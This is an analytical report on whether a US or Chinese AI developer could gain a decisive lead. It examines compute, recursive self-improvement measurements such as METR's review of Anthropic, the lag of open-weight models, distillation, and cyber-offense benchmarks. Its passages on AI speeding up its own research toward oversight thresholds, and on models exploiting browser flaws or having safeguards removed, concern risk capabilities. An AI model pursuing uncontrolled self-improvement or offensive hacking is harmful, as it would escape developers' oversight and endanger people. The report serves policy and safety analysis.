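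Almost all of the 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing progress depended on hardware. There is also a simpler reason to think that chips matter more when progress is slow. If capability doubles every two years, a two-year lead in models makes the leader only twice as capable, compared with 64 times at the faster pace considered earlier. At either pace, a country with ten times its rival's computing power can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Slow progress also gives those copies more years to do useful work and earn money for more chips.

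ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes this advantage as "10x more AI workers" and treats it as a better measure of leadership than having the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than they affect any individual training run. China might have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

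Newer models strengthen the argument because they use more computing power after training. In the ChinaTalk conversation *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Jordan Schneider said that countries would need far more computing power if models spent minutes or an hour on each answer. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and policy, agreed and added that training and deployment were becoming harder to separate, because developers already use finished models to create data and feedback for training new ones. If so, the chips a country buys to run AI can also help it build better AI, which would mean a higher β in the RAND model.

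America has a large advantage in chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead. American chips are also better. According to ChinaTalk, it might take 300,000 of China's leading chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If the same ratio held for all the chips on each side, America's lead in computing power would be about ninefold. Scott Alexander put it at tenfold in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and estimated that this was equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

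The advantage depends heavily on policy. Alexander cited projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales of one of its most cost-effective chips, the ratio would fall to about two.

A lead in chips grows only if the leader invests more heavily, gets a better return or learns more from what it deploys. If both countries reinvest the same share of their income and get the same return, a tenfold lead stays tenfold. The lead can also shrink as the follower builds its own factories. With the range of values Sytsma took from construction times, a tenfold hardware lead not supported by new income would fall to about threefold in two to seven years.

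The best reply to the argument is that slow progress gives the follower time to make its own chips. The AI Futures Project expects America to win in its own scenario, where AI research accelerates sharply in 2027 and 2028. But its *Why America Wins* agrees that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s. It also says China can supply electricity more easily in the long run, although it doesn't expect electricity to hold America back by 2028.

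China might not need equally good chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* points out that chips a quarter as efficient can be worth running where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips, and China would have to make several times as many. That is a serious obstacle while its factories can't meet demand, but a smaller one if it has another ten years to build more factories.

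A compute advantage is worth more if AI improves slowly after it becomes useful, while the reply to this argument is strongest if AI becomes useful late. If AI could do a large share of office work by 2028 and then improved slowly, America would have several years to earn money from its extra chips before China caught up. If AI reached that level only in 2040, the advantage in chips might be gone before it was worth much.

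Slow progress after an early arrival might still favour China. Alexander reports that Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, they accept having models one or two years behind America's and focus on using them in robots, drones and factories. Sytsma's summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, also mentions China's record of large-scale infrastructure building and technology deployment as a possible route to an advantage without the best models. The loop between deployment, income and hardware would then favour China, and America could fall behind economically despite having better models.

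## Whether AI research is starting to speed itself up

In RAND's simulations, almost all enormous leads occurred in runs where AI progress reinforced itself. Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff depends on the same feedback, but Scott Alexander doubted that AI could take off overnight as long as computing power was the limiting resource. This disagreement was mostly theoretical for years, but in 2026 AI companies and outside researchers began to publish measurements relevant to it.

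### How the loop works

AI systems help with AI research by writing code, running experiments and, in some projects, proposing ideas. The research improves algorithms, so developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this *algorithmic efficiency*. One simple measure of it is the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. With better algorithms, the same chips can train more capable systems and run more copies of them, which then do the next round of research.

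Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they define the term differently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies. Others, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Technical primer*, reserve it for AI development with no human intervention.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But an explosion isn't guaranteed if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research.

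The outcome therefore depends on the return to research, which economists often write as *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and their monthly output rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of the research total takes twice as much work as the last. If *r* is 2, each doubling makes software four times as efficient, so the AI systems work four times as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. If *r* is 0.5, they work only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

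| Doubling of total research | Months it takes if *r* = 2 | Software efficiency afterwards | Months it takes if *r* = 0.5 | Software efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Second | 6 | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 64 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 256 | 34 | 4 |

When *r* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles every 12 months. Progress keeps speeding up if *r* is higher and keeps slowing down if it is lower. Efficiency grows 256-fold in less than two years with *r* at 2, but takes more than seven years to grow fourfold with *r* at 0.5.

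If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, but it may not go very far. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also considers how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software is from its limits. *r* could start above 1 and fall below it as software approaches those limits.

### Estimates of the return to research

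Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that AI systems able to do all of this research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress without more chips. Their estimates describe what could happen once AI does the research, and they did not find that software progress would accelerate without that help.

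Past data leave a lot of room for disagreement about *r*. One way to estimate it is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings a year. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected suggest that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort as a whole has tripled each year, these estimates put *r* at about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1, so the conclusion about whether the loop accelerates depends on which study is used.

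These figures also come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips, so an *r* measured in those years may be too high.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to Eth and Davidson's conclusion is that finding better algorithms takes computing power, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. Linch (2026) argues by analogy in *AI is already massively speeding up AI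 research* that the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can replace some of the experiments. If every advance needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra AI researchers soon add nothing. But good researchers may choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop sooner when an idea isn't working. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experiments from changes in the relative price of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

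Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of computing power, but they think there may be workarounds. For example, better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments need. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run about twice as many experiments of the same kind. This argument is weaker if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, because the larger experiments offset the savings. Algorithmic progress has so far depended on a growing supply of computing power, and nobody has seen how it would continue without one.

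Eth and Davidson also considered training time, which is months for a model built from scratch. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks other researchers have neglected this limit. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each round of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. In the example with *r* at 2, the fourth doubling would take six weeks, which is impossible if each round takes three months. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and a leader whose systems improved tenfold every three months would have little need for faster growth.

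AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to a tenth. The total then falls by 45%. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would fall by only another 5 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the other part too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model.

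According to The Decoder, code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI was writing code faster than people could check it.

Spending AI income on more chips, as the leader does in RAND's model, could sustain acceleration even if the software loop couldn't, but the acceleration would be slower.

### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Three claims about AI progress are easy to confuse. The weakest is that progress is fast, which would be true if capability had doubled every four months for years. A stronger claim is that progress is accelerating, which would be true if better research tools had cut that doubling time to two months. The strongest is that progress sustains its own acceleration, so that each gain brings the next one sooner even if an AI company hires nobody and buys no chips.

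If the leader gets a one-off speed-up and the follower later matches it, the ratio between their capabilities widens only once. A small lead grows by itself only if the strongest claim is true, and only while the follower can't copy the leader's advances quickly enough.

Public benchmarks mostly support the claim that AI progress is fast. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capability index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, after slower growth in earlier years. This steady rise means that systems are improving rapidly, but it gives no sign of further acceleration during those two years. The index covers only released models, and companies may be using better ones internally.

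Some apparent accelerations have causes unrelated to AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, without either company needing to speed up.

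A change in training methods could have a similar effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, this length was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster pace to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the budget and spending on it could no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

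### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

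Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't test those models. The blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

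The comparison also depends on Anthropic's pace of progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR noted may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was a quarter faster than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which are probably the easiest for AI companies to train for. But METR pointed out that the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

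METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

The public can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would give others "a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic has some advances that its rivals don't.

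Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was suspicious of METR's close ties to the industry and of the timing of its report, since Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A report of rapid progress might please investors, but this one also drew attention to a safety threshold that Anthropic had said it had not reached. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

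Anthropic had defined that threshold as the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models already had. A few days before METR published its review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

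### Other evidence from the companies

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

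If the 12-fold figure were anywhere near right, it would support the people who expect bottlenecks. A 12-fold gain in individual productivity that only doubled the pace of progress would have lost most of its effect between the researcher's own work and the finished model.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its research that AI carries out. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the trend to nearly complete automation by the end of 2027. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, though, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast research advances, and a company could automate a quarter of its research without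 speeding up much if people could already do that quarter easily.

OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" has a similar limitation, because it gives no figure for how much faster the company's models are improving as a result. In a September post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said the system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

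There is even less evidence from Google. In a piece titled *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability in points on Epoch's index and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents launched. At 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would make research about seven times as productive each year, while a 9% gain would make it a little over three times as productive.

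They concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough but seemed to be strengthening. Their 9% is a rough estimate based on the same kind of self-reporting that METR distrusts, and they stressed that both the data and the model are very uncertain. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is further from the threshold than it looks.

Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, and his paper came out seven weeks before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The two results can both be true, because a loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose that every 1% improvement in software makes the AI researchers good enough to find another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The original 1% then becomes 2%. Software improves twice as fast as it would without the loop as long as people and chips keep pushing progress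 forward from outside, but most of the progress stops if that outside push stops.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% is 60% of the 15% they think is needed. In this example, each 1% of improvement would lead to 0.6% more, making software progress 2.5 times as fast in the long run. So a doubling is about what one might expect from a strong loop that can't yet sustain itself. The comparison is rough because METR measured benchmark scores, which also depend on training compute. If compute had supplied half of earlier progress and its contribution stayed the same, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double. Each 1% would then lead to about 0.67% more, still below the 1% needed for the loop to sustain itself.

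The same arithmetic shows why a loop near the threshold could be dangerous. Going from 0.5% to 0.6% raises the long-run speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while going from 0.8% to 0.9% raises it from 5 to 10 times. At 1%, the speed keeps rising until something else limits it. A modest improvement in AI's research ability could therefore matter much more in 2027 than a similar one did in 2025, and measurement errors of the size that METR reports would make it hard to know how close the loop was to the threshold.

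METR did not claim that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic employees told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic's supply of chips has also kept growing, and some sceptics, according to Hyperdimensional, attribute the company's gains to spending on computing power that was growing even faster than its models were improving. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration answers part of this objection, but companies also buy chips to run experiments and AI systems that do research. To test whether progress is self-sustaining, a company would have to hold its staff and computing power constant and see whether progress still accelerated, and no leading company has any reason to do that.

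METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This counts against the compute objection, at least for a company that can keep buying chips. But METR changed its mind several times as more information came in, and said it was not confident in its conclusion. AISI, writing at the end of November, thought progress could slow down as well as speed up. Outsiders could judge this better if AI companies published how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

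Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. AI could improve ever faster at writing efficient code, which a computer can check in minutes, while making ordinary progress in medicine or manufacturing, where a test can take months. The leader's advantage would then grow quickly on the measures AI companies watch most closely, but much more slowly in the work its government hoped to use AI for.

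## How far behind followers are, and whether the gap is closing

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, its rivals will fall further behind in capability unless they copy or rediscover each advance sooner than they used to. Their record so far is the best guide to whether they can, but people interpret it very differently. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Some experts had put it at three years or more in late 2022. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, and the article covered Alibaba's new model. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the lead at two to three months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April and found it about eight months behind.

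### What the measurements show

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. This is close to comparing China with the United States because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the world's best models by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average for January to May 2026 at four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better.

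The "not clearly better" test is generous to open-weight models. Because scores on the index are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag, of about seven months, since it averaged 8 points and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year.

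Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the comparison ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but several have since. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 to o3's 147.3. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2.

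CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model from June that was probably the best open-weight model at the time. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities and remove its safeguards.

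The newest estimates are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October 2026 put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, six to seven months behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
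| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many tests | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, many tests | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, many tests | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
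| AISI | The same | Models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, with different tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap narrowed a lot between 2023 and early 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual coding tasks, found that open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up. The earlier figure of "three years or more" was probably too high, since the measured lag behind GPT-4 was 14 months, so the gap probably narrowed less than that figure implies.

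The trend is less clear after early 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk, while Epoch's general estimate rose by a month. The October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again. Most of these estimates fit a lag of roughly four to eight months that has lasted almost two years.

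### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and came just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less.

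A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a much less favorable result for hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

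The comparison was preliminary and used few tests, and the American models ran without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face. Even so, the difference is too large to say that the American lead in this field has been "erased". The Decoder noted that in CAISI's data, both countries' hacking scores have risen since early 2025, but China's have always been lower.

Kimi K3 ranked third in July, but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The drop shows how quickly American companies were releasing better models, but not how much better those models were, because a slightly better model pushes Kimi K3 down one place, just as a model twice as good does. For the same reason, its third place in July didn't show how close Moonshot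 was to the top.

### Why the measures disagree

A follower looks closest to the leader on the day it releases a model. Suppose it releases one every six months, and each matches the frontier of four months earlier. The follower is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before its next release, because its best model hasn't changed. Its average lag is seven months. Epoch's daily averages account for this. AISI compares release dates, which gives each model's smallest lag. The headlines about Kimi K3 also caught the gap near its smallest, because they appeared within days of the model's release.

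The lag also depends on how the leader's progress is spread over time. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index. It scored 51, as GPT-5.4 had in March, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4 months are what Gan calls calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's level. This doesn't measure how long Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, would need to get from 51 to 60.

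The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in test scores. On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the score rose evenly, a seven-month lag on this test equals about 36 percentage points, but it may equal less than one point on a test that every good model has nearly mastered. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show this difference.

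| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Attacking flaws in browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The models look equal in the first two rows but not on the last two tests, which leave much more room for a better model to score higher.

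The dispute over whether China has caught up comes partly from this compression. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", although it noted growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are. The figures behind this conclusion, reported by Business Today (2026), showed that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. On Epoch's index, however, no Chinese model had taken the lead by the end of 2025.

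The 2.7% appears to come from the same kind of user ranking as the percentages Abiri cited. Top models on such rankings have about 1,500 points, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the zero point is arbitrary. If the ranking's owners added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall to 1.6% even though no model had changed. Users also can't easily tell two models apart if both answer their question well, so the ranking may miss differences on harder work.

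Followers may also do worse on tasks they haven't prepared for. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models generally do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. This effect can't be fully separated from difficulty in CAISI's table, because the gap is almost as large on ExploitBench, which is public.

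Both problems make followers look closer than they are, and so does leaving out unreleased models like those METR saw at Anthropic. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but a company that releases the weights of its best models soon after training presumably has less in reserve.

However, AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. This probably makes the measured gap slightly too large.

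### The dispute over copying

If followers stay close mainly by copying what leaders release, the leaders have some control over the gap. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from some of the most advanced American models. The agencies called this "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to The Korea Times. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data, as Axios reported. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their users' requests to Claude.

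The Chinese government rejected the agencies' claims. It said that many AI companies use distillation, asked the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", and accused it of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the newspaper that distillation is standard in the industry, but that the agencies were making a narrower charge about unauthorised access and restricted capabilities. She called the allegations contested, but said the United States had focused mostly on controlling AI's inputs, especially chips, and was now discovering that a model's answers can transfer technology too.

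Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Gan's 81% figure is for diffusion as a whole, and he assumed it for his scenario. Chow credits better algorithms and a strategy of "fast following", and Axios adds smuggled chips.

Distillation should keep a follower close but rarely put it ahead, and Chinese models have followed that pattern on Epoch's index since 2023. But a follower with good ideas of its own and too few chips might also stay close behind. The win by Moonshot's Kimi K3 in front-end coding is harder to explain by imitation alone. Moonshot must have added something of its own or combined the strengths of several American models.

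The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. This is plausible, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a developer who trains on their answers would see few examples of a good attack. But this explanation doesn't fit GLM-5.2. If Z.ai also relied on American models' answers, GLM-5.2 should have been weaker at hacking than it was overall. According to CAISI, however, its hacking ability matched that of an American model released in February 2026, while its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025.

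As ChinaTalk's calculation suggested, a leader might widen the gap by holding back its models, but public measurements could miss this. Suppose a follower always stays four months behind the best released model, and the leader starts holding back each new model for six months. The follower would end up ten months behind the leader's internal systems, but a comparison of released models would still show a gap of four months. The follower's own research would make the real gap smaller than ten months, but nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much.

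Holding models back also costs the leader income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue rate past $65 billion. These two models are also cheaper than their American rivals. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Customers who can't get the best American model may find that a Chinese model a few months behind is good enough, and the leader would then have less money for the chips and experiments that keep it ahead.

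### Whether followers could keep up with faster progress

So far, the evidence supports the prediction that gradual progress will keep rivals close. The best score on Epoch's index has risen steadily, and no leader has stayed far ahead for long, even after OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

But this record comes from a period when leaders sold access to most of their best models and progress was fairly steady. If the frontier moved at 28 points a year instead of 14, a seven-month lag would put followers about 16 points behind instead of 8. To stay 8 points behind, they would have to cut their lag to three and a half months. Some of the work of catching up is hard to speed up, such as training a large model or getting enough chips to train it on. Followers could use AI to speed up their own research, but their AI would be weaker than the leaders'.

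The jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 offers some evidence of how quickly followers catch up after a sudden advance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 occasionally completed the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed it in most attempts. Followers had therefore reproduced part of the jump quickly but had not closed the gap. This was a single jump in one field, and it came while Chinese companies could still learn from most American releases.

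If followers repeat each speed-up after a fixed delay, the gap in points will grow before the lag in months does. Epoch estimates that open-weight models were about 7 points behind up to October 2025 and 8 points behind in early 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), a difference too small to show that the gap has started to grow. If a gap has opened between unreleased models, it will not appear in these figures until the leader releases its own.

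## Whether a capability lead can be turned into lasting power

If followers stay four to eight months behind, the leader has that long before anyone else can match its best systems. The value of that time depends on whether the leader can use it to gain lasting power. The most famous test of this came after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

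The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, the 49-month gap on Bostrom's list. That is at least six times as long as the current lag in AI, but for most of it the United States had few bombs and few aircraft to deliver them. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each took some 40 people about two days to assemble, and only a few dozen bombers could carry one. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not think the attacks alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

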